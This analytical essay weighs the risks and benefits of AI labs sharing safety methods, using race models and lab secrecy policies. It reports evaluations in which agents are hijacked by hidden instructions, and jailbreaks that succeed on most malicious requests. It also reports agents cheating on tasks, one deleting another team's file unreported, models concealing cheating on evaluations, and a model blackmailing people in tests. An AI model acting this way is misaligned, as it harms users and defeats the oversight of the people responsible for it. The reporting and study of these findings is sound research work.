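For comparison, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a borrowed technique unrelated to alignment. The model's errors sometimes jumped suddenly during training, and DeepSeek found that limiting certain values inside the network, mostly to between −10 and 10, helped prevent this without hurting performance. It credited the technique to OpenAI. DeepSeek also published its own fix for the same problem, though it could not fully explain why either one worked. It had a clear reason to adopt the borrowed technique without being persuaded, because the technique helped rescue expensive training runs.

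Technical reports don't record everything developers copy. A company is more likely to describe a method that raised its scores than a filter it added, and it may withhold details of its safeguards to avoid helping attackers. A citation also doesn't show whether a developer would have used the method anyway. DeepSeek might have used its own model as a judge without Anthropic's paper, since it needed some way to reward answers that a program couldn't check.

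Shared testing tools can have an effect even if the rival never uses them, because a government or a customer can use them to discover weaknesses that the developer hasn't looked for or doesn't want to discuss. The developer still has to fix those weaknesses. AISI publishes Inspect, free software for running tests on AI models. CAISI used it to build its own version of the browser-attack test, then ran the test on GLM-5.2 using its own servers. It didn't need Z.ai's help because GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters. Z.ai had published no results of its own on the model's safeguards or its resistance to hijacking.

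### How much safety varies between developers

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. Some tests tried to hijack AI agents by hiding malicious instructions in something they would read, such as an email. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on leading American models. In a simulated workplace, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

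CAISI's job includes promoting American leadership in AI, and the Commerce Secretary used the results to argue against relying on foreign models. CAISI also tested DeepSeek's downloadable models and not its online service, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* points out, so the results would not reflect any extra filters on that service. Still, the differences are very large, and the later attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro by researchers outside government also succeeded almost every time.

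These results came nine months after DeepSeek described using constitutional AI. The models might have been even easier to misuse without it, so the results don't show that the method failed. But a developer can adopt a technique from safety research and still sell a model with weak safeguards.

Lack of skill is an unlikely explanation. CAISI later estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models in capability, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. A company that close to the frontier could probably train a model to refuse more requests. DeepSeek may have had other priorities, or it may have lacked the details that leading labs keep to themselves. Publishing those details would help only in the second case.

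GLM-5.2 did better than DeepSeek's models. None of the public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried against it worked. It answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models tested, though many more than the American ones. CAISI did not investigate how Z.ai had trained the model, so the improvement can't be credited to published methods. But the results do show that a Chinese open-weight model can be harder to hijack than DeepSeek's were.

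The security company Gray Swan launched a public comparison of many more models in December 2026. Part of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with each variant run five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, meets the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or oversteps a limit it should respect. For example, one agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without reporting this.

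The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
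| Four open-weight models | Several | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Open-weight models from Nvidia and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot had some of the worst results, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

Small differences in the table deserve little weight. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so it may not cheat less than Gemini 4 Neon. Chance can't explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself, although it also sells private ones to AI developers. It keeps the test scenarios secret so that developers can't train on them.

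Google had both the best score outside OpenAI and Anthropic (8.0%) and the worst score overall (62.8%), which suggests that knowing how to reduce cheating isn't enough. Timing may explain some of the gap, since Google probably finished Gemini 3.8 Flash before Gemini 4 and may have learned something in between. Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon make a fairer comparison because their tracker entries are dated only six days apart. Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Neon, though with so few scenarios the true difference could be smaller. If a company's own safety methods don't reach all its models equally, methods from a competitor's paper are unlikely to either.

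Developers also rank differently depending on the hazard. Faisal writes that Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting hidden malicious instructions, while attackers given 15 attempts got past Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. So no single developer sets the safety floor for every hazard, and a lab near the top of one list may have something to learn from a lab it beats on another.

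### False confidence

A shared method may do harm if it fixes only the visible part of a problem. In Kouremetis's experiment, warnings against cheating made models search the web less, but some began probing the testing system for answers instead. A developer that only watched for web searches would think the warning had worked better than it had. The developer couldn't rely on asking the model whether it had cheated, either. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations, and CyberScoop adds that models failed to acknowledge it. When users challenged them, the models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

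Shared tests can mislead in the same way. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, recommends shared tests for hijacking but warns that they must keep changing, because a system that withstands known attacks may still fall to new ones. For example, CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with the most effective of 31 public attacks for each situation, and none of them hijacked the model, so a developer who ran only those attacks would have seen a perfect score. CAISI then used a program that kept revising its attacks, and GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

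A developer that trusts a safety method may also take more risk. Insurance can make people less careful because someone else will pay for the damage, which economists call moral hazard. The comparison with AI safety is loose, since a developer that adopts a safety method still has to pay for its own accidents. But Trout points out that a company can't pay more than it owns. In a catastrophe, most of the cost would fall on other people whether or not the company had insurance.

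Trout's distinction between how carefully people do something and how much of it they do is useful here. A driver with better brakes might drive no less carefully but drive more miles. Likewise, a developer whose agents cheat less might put them to work on many more tasks. If $N$ is the number of tasks before the change, $N'$ is the number afterwards, and the method removes a share $s$ of the harm per task, total harm falls only if

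$$\frac{N'}{N} < \frac{1}{1-s}$$

A method that removes 40% of the harm per task stops reducing total harm once the developer runs 1.67 times as many tasks. Kouremetis's strictest warning cut cheating by about 74%, so on those figures the number of tasks would have to grow nearly fourfold to cancel the benefit. A fast-growing business could easily grow that much, but much of the growth would probably have happened without the warning, and only the growth the warning causes offsets its benefit. Tasks can also become more consequential. A company that lets an agent tidy shared folders may later trust it with the payroll, where each act of cheating does more damage.

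The usual reply is that partial safety still reduces harm, which is clearly true for many harms. If one developer's agents cheat a quarter as often while doing the same work, they delete fewer files that other people need. The benefit depends little on whether other developers' agents still cheat, because each developer that improves reduces the total harm.

The reply is weaker when an attacker needs to succeed only once and can keep trying. Gray Swan also measures how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. The figure was 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability $p$, the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be $1-(1-p)^k$.

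| Attempts | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 6.2% |
| 20 | 44% | 72% |
| 100 | 95% | 99.8% |

Real attempts aren't independent. A trick that fails once will probably fail again, and a company can ban an account after several suspicious requests, so the figures for 100 attempts are probably too high. Even so, a shared method that halves the success rate of each attempt will stop many people who try once or twice, but far fewer of those who keep trying.

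CAISI notes that people who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its refusals altogether. Teaching the model's developer a better way to train refusals would still protect against casual misuse and users who don't know how to alter a model. But it would do little to stop a skilled group that wanted a weapon, even if every other developer had fully adopted the method.

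## How large must the spillover be before sharing does more harm than good?

The simple algebraic rule below illustrates when the safety benefit of sharing a technique outweighs the capability spillover. Its numbers are invented.

### A break-even rule

Suppose a leading lab and one rival are both trying to build a system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and the risk depends on which of them deploys such a system first. The rule needs six quantities:

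- $q$ is the chance that the rival deploys first if the lab shares nothing
- $d$ is the chance of a catastrophe if the rival deploys first
- $k$ is the chance of a catastrophe if the leader deploys first
- $a$ is the chance that the rival adopts the shared technique
- $e$ is the share of the rival's risk that the technique removes once the rival adopts it
- $s$ is the amount by which capability spillover raises $q$

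Without sharing, the total risk is

$$qd + (1-q)k$$

With sharing, the rival's chance of deploying first rises to $q+s$, while its average chance of causing a catastrophe falls to $d(1-ae)$. The total risk becomes

$$(q+s)\,d(1-ae) + (1-q-s)\,k$$

Subtracting the first expression from the second shows that sharing lowers the total risk when

$$s\,\big(d(1-ae) - k\big) < q\,d\,a\,e$$

The right-hand side is the benefit of making the rival safer when it would have deployed first anyway. The left-hand side is the harm from the extra cases in which the rival overtakes the leader. The bracket measures how much more dangerous the rival still is than the leader. If the bracket is zero or negative, the rival is at least as safe as the leader, and a larger $s$ does no harm.

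If $q = 0.3$, $d = 0.2$, $k = 0.1$ and $e = 0.4$, the total risk without sharing is 13%. With $a = 0.5$, the bracket is 0.06 and the right-hand side is 0.012, so sharing helps as long as $s$ is below 0.20. With $a = 0.1$, the limit drops to about 0.026.

| Chance that the rival adopts the technique | Limit on $s$ | Rival's chance of deploying first at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.026 | 32.6% |
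| 25% | 0.075 | 37.5% |
| 50% | 0.20 | 50% |
| 75% | 0.45 | 75% |
| 87.5% | 0.70 | 100% |

If the probability of adoption is above 87.5%, sharing lowers the risk even when the spillover makes the rival certain to deploy first. If the rival will probably ignore the safety part, even a small boost is enough for sharing to do more harm than good. Developers have often failed to adopt safety methods they could have used, so the upper rows, where adoption is less likely, may be more realistic.

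Nobody knows $d$ or $k$, but a lab can sometimes decide without them. The worst case for sharing is a perfectly safe leader, with $k = 0$. Then $d$ cancels out, and sharing helps if

$$\frac{q+s}{q} < \frac{1}{1-ae}$$

With $a = 0.5$, the rival's chance of deploying first can rise by up to a quarter, from 30% to 37.5%. With $a = 0.1$, it can rise only to about 31%. If the lab expects a smaller rise than the limit for its value of $a$, sharing passes the test no matter how dangerous the two developers are.

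### Can the rival take the capability without the safety?

The rule assumes that the rival gets the spillover whether or not it adopts the technique. That is realistic if a paper contains an idea for making training cheaper, which the rival can use without adopting the technique. The assumption also fits RLHF, which a developer can use for helpfulness alone.

Other techniques may come as a package. If the rival gains capability only by adopting the whole technique, and $s$ is the spillover in that case, the change in total risk is

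$$a\,\big[\,s\,\big(d(1-e)-k\big) - q\,d\,e\,\big]$$

Here $a$ multiplies every term, so a low chance of adoption shrinks the benefit but can't turn it into harm. With the numbers above, sharing lowers the risk for any possible $s$, even if the rival has only a 10% chance of adopting the technique. So it matters a great deal whether a rival can separate the useful part of a method from the safe part, and a lab may be able to influence this by how it designs and releases the method.

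### Less time for everyone

So far, the rule covers only a change in who deploys first. Sharing may also bring forward the date when anybody deploys a dangerous system, which leaves everyone less time to prepare. If $t$ is the risk this adds, sharing helps when

$$s\,\big(d(1-ae)-k\big) + t < q\,d\,a\,e$$

With $a = 0.5$ and $s = 0.05$, the first term is 0.003, so sharing still helps if $t$ is below 0.009, or 0.9 percentage points. With $a = 0.1$ and the same spillover, sharing does more harm than good even if $t$ is zero.

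*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) explains why lost time could matter. If AI development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before it is replaced, so they will have done less safety work by the time AI reaches any given level of capability. Laws and international agreements also take time, and better AI can speed them up only to a limited extent. But the paper acknowledges that safety research may depend on advanced systems, as Christiano also argued, and that such systems could do some of the research themselves.

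Suppose that each month of preparation lowers the risk by half a percentage point. The limit on $t$ would then be 1.8 months, or about eight weeks, and sharing would stop helping once it brought dangerous systems forward by that much. Habryka's highest estimate for RLHF's effect was also about eight weeks, though sharing the method with rivals would account for only part of that.

### What the rule leaves out

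The rule treats $d$ and $k$ as fixed, but developers may become more or less careful when a rival catches up. With $a = 0.5$, $s = 0.05$ and no lost time, sharing cuts the total risk from 13% to 12.1%, and the leader still deploys first 65% of the time. If the leader hurried because its lead was shorter, and its own risk rose from 10% to 11.4%, the benefit would disappear.

It is less clear how the rival would react. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 model of competition between states, finds that a state that is behind will wait to use a risky technology until it catches up, if it is not very capable or the states are only moderately hostile. In those conditions, a spillover that closes the gap could lead to earlier deployment. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests the opposite. People played a simplified race, and their position and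 their rivals' behaviour affected how often they chose unsafe development. Their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices once the researchers accounted for these two factors. If companies behave similarly, leaving a rival far behind could make it more reckless. The experiment is weak evidence about companies, though, because the finding comes from exploratory analyses of a game.

Developers might also take more risk elsewhere if safety becomes easier to achieve. The *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, lets users explore what happens after every developer learns of a safety breakthrough. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* concludes that technical safety research alone may not be enough.

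The rule also covers only one rival and one kind of harm. It leaves out the benefit of preventing everyday harms, such as lost files, and the way sharing can weaken labs' incentive to fund their own safety research.

### How racing affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced a model of how careful developers choose to be when $n$ teams race to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

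The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and $1-\eta$ to each loser, where $\eta$ measures enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so if $\eta = 1$, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model assumes a Nash equilibrium, in which each team does the best it can given what the others do.

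The teams' choices depend on what they know. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team chooses a safety level of $\mu/(\eta n)$. If a team knows only its own capability $x$, it chooses $x/(\eta n - \eta + 1)$. If everyone knows everything, the top team chooses $\Delta/\eta$, where $\Delta$ is its lead over the second team. None of these levels can exceed 1. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

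| Enmity $\eta$ | Capability range $\mu$ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. Openness is worse than secrecy in the second row but better in the third, so it is less clear whether teams should know about each other.

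This model is a poor guide to sharing safety methods with a rival, because it leaves out the main benefit. When everyone knows everything, the most capable team always wins, so making the second team safer does not change the risk. Spillover can still do harm by shrinking the leader's advantage. With $\eta = 1$, cutting that advantage from 0.4 to 0.3 raises the chance of disaster from 60% to 70%.

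By contrast, a safety technique that is new to both teams and halves the progress they give up for safety has mathematically the same effect as doubling $\mu$. The first two rows show how much that helps. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest that sharing technologies or discoveries could reduce enmity by building trust. Halving enmity would cut the risk from 67% to 42% when $\mu = 1$ and everyone knows everything, although the model can't be used to estimate how much sharing that would take.

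### When the leader might lose

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extended this model to allow for luck. In their version, two states compete, and state $i$ wins with probability

$$\frac{e^{m v_i}}{e^{m v_i}+e^{m v_j}}$$

Here $v$ is a state's capability minus its safety level, and $m$ measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if $m = 1$, 73% if $m = 5$ and 98% if $m = 20$. When $m$ is small, the state that is behind may well win by luck, so its safety matters too.

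Risk usually rises with $m$. When $m$ is high, a small lead almost guarantees victory, so two evenly matched states have a strong reason to cut safety. They gain little from doing so when luck decides most of the outcome. The effect of openness also depends on $m$. In one of the paper's main examples, knowing each other's capabilities makes states safer when $m$ is below about 6 and less safe when it is higher.

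Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to show the danger of secrecy. The Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal, and the United States, thinking it was behind, rapidly built more missiles. In 1961 the Americans learned that they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik shows the opposite effect, because it revealed that the two countries were close, which pushed the United States to hurry. These examples illustrate the mechanism but don't test the model, since many other things also influenced both races.

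The researchers also considered what happens if the loser's tests can cause a disaster. If enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its capability, making the loser's safety matter as much as the winner's reduces both states' safety levels to 55% of what they were, unless they were already at the maximum. Each state benefits less from its own caution, so it takes less care.

In a plain-language summary, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager conclude that policymakers in this situation should pay more attention to the most capable developers, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader. A smaller lab that finds a good safety method may do more good by giving it to the leader, although most discussion of sharing concerns what a leader should give its rivals. The researchers also warn against relying too much on any one model, including their own.

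### When developers can respond to each other

In the models above, each developer chooses how careful to be only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed at any time. Society can handle AI safely up to a certain level of capability, and this safety threshold rises at a speed $g$, where 1 is the fastest a firm can advance. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

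Suppose this risk has a constant rate $\lambda$ above the threshold and is zero below it. Starting level at the threshold, two firms would earn at least as much by both keeping pace with it as by both racing if

$$\lambda \ge (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

Here $\alpha-\beta$ is the rate at which each firm's profits grow when both advance at full speed. If that rate is 10% a year and $g = 0.5$, keeping pace becomes worthwhile once the risk reaches 5% a year. Fudenberg and Koh treat $g$ as fixed, but sharing safety research could raise it. At $g = 0.8$, the threshold falls to 2% a year.

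Firms may still race even if safety progress speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh show that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances at almost the maximum rate of capability progress. A firm that expects its rival to race may lose more by holding back than by racing too.

They also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for longer. Armstrong and colleagues find that information can be dangerous, but they model a single choice, in which learning that a rival is close gives a firm a reason to cut corners. Over a long contest, a firm that sees its rival speed up can respond before it has fallen far behind, so the rival has less to gain by speeding up.

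The harm from sharing also depends on the number of competitors. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, described by UChicago Harris (2026), each firm shifts resources from safety to speed as more firms enter the race. If publishing a method helps a new developer reach the frontier, it could therefore make the existing developers less careful. A rule that considers only one rival leaves out this harm.

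### When sharing pays for the lab itself

The philosopher Michael Strevens built a model to explain why scientists share their results even though they compete to make discoveries first. If sharing speeds up every group by the same factor, it doesn't change who is likely to win, and everyone is more likely to succeed.

Suppose two labs are working towards the same breakthrough, and in any short period the leader is three times as likely as its rival to make it. The leader then has a 75% chance of making it first. If exchanging information doubles both labs' speed, that chance stays at 75%. If it makes the leader 10% faster and the rival twice as fast, the leader's chance falls to 3.3/5.3, or about 62%. That drop is an $s$ of about 0.13 in the break-even rule.

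Labs could agree to share safety techniques that have no capability spillover without reducing their chances of winning the AI race. An agreement is harder to sustain when it covers techniques that help one lab more than another, because the lab that would lose ground has a reason to break it.

In Remco Heesen's model of scientific publishing, scientists work through a project in stages and get credit for each stage they publish first. They have a reason to publish each stage straight away if the early stages earn at least as much credit, relative to their difficulty, as the later ones. AI developers probably earn most of their money at the end, when they have a product to sell, so they have less reason to reveal the earlier steps.

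### What a developer can build and what it can build safely

A shared technique may leave a rival safer but still dangerous. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), Carlsmith defines a developer's "capability frontier" as the most powerful AI it has built or deployed, and its "safety range" as the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety progress extends the range, risk evaluation shows the developer how close it is to the limit, and "capability restraint" is the ability to stop before exceeding it.

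Suppose a rival has built AI at level 60 on some scale but can only handle level 50 safely. A shared technique raises the safe level to 58, and the spillover raises what the rival builds to 63. The gap has shrunk from 10 to 5, but the rival is still above its safe level. Whether sharing has helped depends on how risk grows with the gap. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, risk can jump as soon as a developer crosses its safe level, and can also rise as it goes further. If most of the risk comes from the jump, narrowing the gap without closing it achieves little, and $e$ in the break-even rule is close to zero. If the risk rises gradually, the same improvement could help a lot.

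The benefit of sharing also depends on the rival's restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that there is little use in learning that a system is dangerous if the developer can't stop. A shared test for dangerous capabilities may therefore do little good if the rival is determined to race, even if the test is accurate and the rival runs it. Carlsmith adds that a developer that knows how to build a system safely can still choose an unsafe way of doing it.

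### Sharing capability in exchange for restraint

A leading developer can offer a rival gains in capability in exchange for restraint, though every calculation so far has counted such gains as a harm. *The IAEA Solution*, a 2022 paper by Stafford and Trager, models a deal in which the developer that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. Its title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and checks that they aren't using it to build weapons.

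The leader could offer money instead, but the rival may not trust it to keep paying. Shared technology lets the rival resume the race if the leader breaks its promise, which gives the leader a reason to keep it. This works even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

When the rewards for winning are high, the deal can prevent a race only if the gap between the leader and its rival is neither too small nor too large. This is probably because a rival close behind has too much to gain from racing, while one far behind poses too little threat for the leader to honor the deal.

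In the break-even rule, a successful deal makes $s$ negative, because the rival becomes less likely to deploy a dangerous system first even though its other technology improves. The leader would have to find discoveries that are valuable to the rival but don't help much with the technology the rival has given up. That may be difficult in AI, where developers use much of the same hardware, software and expertise for harmless and dangerous systems.

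## When do labs and researchers withhold safety methods, and should they?

Some organisations withhold safety research because they fear it would speed up the development of dangerous AI. Others may do so to keep an advantage over their competitors. A lab that markets itself as the safest, for example, has a reason to withhold even methods that add no capability and so pose no risk of spillover.

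### MIRI's private research

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, stopped publishing most of its work on AI alignment. MIRI's *2018 update* (2018) calls the policy "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the organisation unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. At the time, most AI researchers posted their papers online before peer review, and Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described MIRI's policy as the most extreme reaction yet to worries about misuse of AI.

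Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, explained the worry about spillover with two comparisons. Interval arithmetic gives a lower and an upper bound for each calculated result, which shows how large the errors could be but doesn't make computers faster. Soares thought MIRI should publish discoveries like that as widely as possible. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to discovering machine learning methods that can. Discoveries of that kind might help people build dangerous AI many years later. Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance which kind a new idea was, so he favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

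He also thought secrecy helped people think. MIRI's researchers, including Soares, had noticed themselves avoiding ideas when they didn't yet know whether those ideas could advance capabilities. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. The policy let them discuss an idea with colleagues first and decide later whether to publish it. This is weak evidence, since it comes from people who already favoured the policy, but the mechanism is plausible.

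MIRI expected that withholding research would make it harder to recruit researchers and raise money, and would reduce feedback from outsiders. Soares was less worried about depriving other researchers of early results, because few of them used MIRI's work. He compared that work to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned the ideas into equations.

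Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". The project sought a new foundation for AI that would be easier to align than today's machine learning. He didn't know whether the researchers had gone about it badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. He did not mention secrecy as a possible cause. Because MIRI has not published the work, outsiders can't judge why it failed or learn from it, and another group could spend years on the same idea.

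MIRI kept most of its other research private too, but research stopped being its main focus in 2023. It now puts policy and communications first, largely because it doubts that anyone will solve the technical problem in time. The predicted difficulty with fundraising did appear when MIRI asked for donations in 2025. A commenter objected that the public had no good way to assess an organisation that withheld most of its work. A MIRI employee replied that it didn't publish full lists of projects and costs because it wanted to be free to try unusual things without justifying each one, not because of secrecy.

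It is hard to say whether the policy did any good. A failed foundation for AI probably wouldn't have helped anyone build a dangerous system, although some of the partial results might have.

### Conjecture's rules for hazardous information

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) has a narrower scope but more detailed rules. An infohazard is information that makes a catastrophe more likely if it spreads. The policy covers only information that could bring AGI closer, such as code that trains networks faster. Staff also can't reveal that the company is interested in a published technique for faster training, because that could draw other developers' attention to it.

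Conjecture's policy classes every project as secret, private or public. Only named individuals can know about a secret project. Staff can discuss a private project with named groups, such as another safety organisation. Each secret or private project has a document that lists who knows about it. Anyone can ask for a new project to be secret, and the company normally agrees. Before private work can be made public, everyone on the project and a strong majority of a panel of trusted outsiders must consent. Conjecture was still recruiting that panel when it released the policy. Anyone who leaks on purpose loses their job, including senior managers.

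The lists exist because secrets are harder to keep when more people know them. If each person has probability $p$ of keeping all of the company's secrets, and people leak independently, the chance that $n$ people all keep them is $p^n$. For 30 people, Conjecture calculates that this chance is 74% if $p$ is 99%, 21% if it is 95% and 4% if it is 90%. With $p$ at 95%, limiting a secret to five people raises the chance from 21% to 77%.

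Only the company's "infohazard coordinator", chief executive Connor Leahy, could see every project. The drawback is that other employees would find it hard to tell whether the company as a whole was making AI safer or speeding it up.

Conjecture published the policy partly so that other organisations would copy it. If two organisations followed similar rules, their researchers could talk more openly with each other. Four months later, Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) reported in the retrospective *Conjecture* that many people had praised the policy but no other organisation had publicly committed to anything similar. As far as they knew, one had done so privately. They also saw no sign that the release of more capable models was slowing.

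Conjecture kept the policy but decided to publish its harmless work faster. It had spent too long polishing papers, and conversations with interpretability researchers had convinced it that many useful results were in short, unpublished experiments. Ben Pace, who had earlier urged the company to publish because he and others could not otherwise evaluate its ideas, commented that the work was better than he had expected.

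### Should researchers do work they can't publish?

*Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* (2023) treats spillover as a serious risk but is much more doubtful about secrecy. It describes AI research as a tree of technologies in which each discovery makes others easier to reach. Some branches lead to beneficial superintelligent AI and others to dangerous superintelligent AI, and the most impatient developers will build whichever they can reach first. Whether a piece of research does good therefore depends on who else will use it and what they will build next.

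Suppose an alignment researcher's plan requires AI systems to cope with unusual inputs, and the researcher works on that first. Other developers can use the results to make their systems work in new settings and ignore the rest of the plan. The essay describes research that opens up entirely new capabilities as a greater concern than research that makes existing products 5% better.

The essay also answers Christiano's argument about RLHF that safety researchers are too few to have much effect on capabilities. The essay's guess is that about 300,000 people work on AI and 300 on alignment. But a large machine learning conference in 2022 had only about 50 papers on robustness in deep learning, so one good paper was about a fiftieth of that year's work on the topic there. Most of those papers were about present-day products, and its guess is that someone who works on robustness with superintelligent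 AI in mind is effectively one of about ten. That last number is little more than a hunch, but the essay is right that a researcher's share of a small specialty can be large even if their share of the whole field is tiny.

The essay argues that if a result would be dangerous in other people's hands, researchers should usually not do the work at all, rather than do it in secret. Secrecy may be justified if they learn something surprising during the work, or if their organisation is close to building superintelligent AI. Otherwise, the essay argues, secret results quickly lose their value, and it calls the case for unpublished research at places like MIRI and Anthropic "pretty weak".

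MIRI could reply that it never knows beforehand which results will be surprising. The disagreement is partly about how often harmless-looking research turns out to be dangerous. If it rarely does, publishing by default and making exceptions carries little risk. But if it often does, a researcher who waits for a warning sign may already have published the ideas that led to the danger. The dispute over publishing interpretability research involves the same uncertainty.

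### Do companies hoard safety research?

*On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay written in 2025, uses the term "safety hoarding" for a company's decision to hold back important safety research for commercial reasons. It suggests several:

- Business customers want reliable models, so being "the only safe lab" helps a company sell.
- Some safety methods improve the product, for example by stopping a model from cheating on tasks.
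- If governments tighten the rules, a company that already knows how to comply can win customers from those that don't.
- A company that publishes a method but finds it too expensive to use will face criticism for not using it.
- Research that reveals a problem without solving it is bad publicity.

The comments on the essay include an example of the last problem. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude had blackmailed people in tests. One commenter complained that the press had then vilified Claude, and that Anthropic was being punished for openness. Another thought Anthropic's own marketing was partly to blame.

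There is fairly good evidence that companies withhold some safety research. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work went unpublished. He mostly meant work on practical problems such as hate speech and hidden malicious instructions. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said OpenAI published most of its research on catastrophic risks, but added that his experience might not be typical. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance when publishing research that drew attention to such risks.

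*On closed-door AI safety research* summarises a Financial Times report that Google DeepMind researchers had to wait six months before publishing "strategic" papers on generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become wary of papers that could help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. An embargo on generative AI papers in general isn't evidence that DeepMind hides safety methods in particular, though it could cover a paper about Gemini's safety problems. Two Anthropic researchers consulted for the essay said staff there were mostly free to publish. One said the company's policy was to publish safety research even when that hurt it commercially, but that it didn't publish everything.

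None of this establishes the motive. The author is confident that companies keep some safety research private but much less confident about why. The author thinks ordinary reasons probably explain most of it. Writing a good paper takes time, and researchers may think a series of small engineering improvements isn't worth one. The author talked to only a few people, though.

The clearest evidence of a commercial motive comes from self-driving cars. The essay cites 2025 interviews by Sandhaus and colleagues, in which people in the industry said safety knowledge gave their companies a competitive edge. They were reluctant to share crash data for that reason. But safety knowledge may be worth more to car companies than to AI companies, because car companies have to show that their vehicles are safe before putting them on the road, and AI companies usually face no such requirement.

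### Why companies might share safety research anyway

There is also an economic argument for AI companies to share safety research even while they hide their work on capabilities. If ChatGPT can't solve a customer's problem, Anthropic can show that Claude can, and the customer may switch. If ChatGPT blackmails a customer, Anthropic will find it harder to prove that Claude never would, because such failures are rare. The customer may instead give up on AI altogether, which hurts both companies. A customer can also recover from a capability failure by trying another model, but nobody can recover from a large enough catastrophe. That risk gives companies a selfish reason to share safety research, as does the industry's shared reputation, which Trout discusses.

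The argument works best for rare and serious failures. It doesn't work for failures that customers can easily see, such as refusing a harmless question that another model answers, or cheating that they notice every week.

A commenter on *On closed-door AI safety research* pointed out that a company loses few sales by sharing a method that prevents only catastrophes, because customers put little pressure on companies to prevent harm to other people. The author replied that many such methods protect customers too. A model that secretly uses a company's computers for its own purposes may be a sign of a much greater danger, but it also wastes the customer's money.

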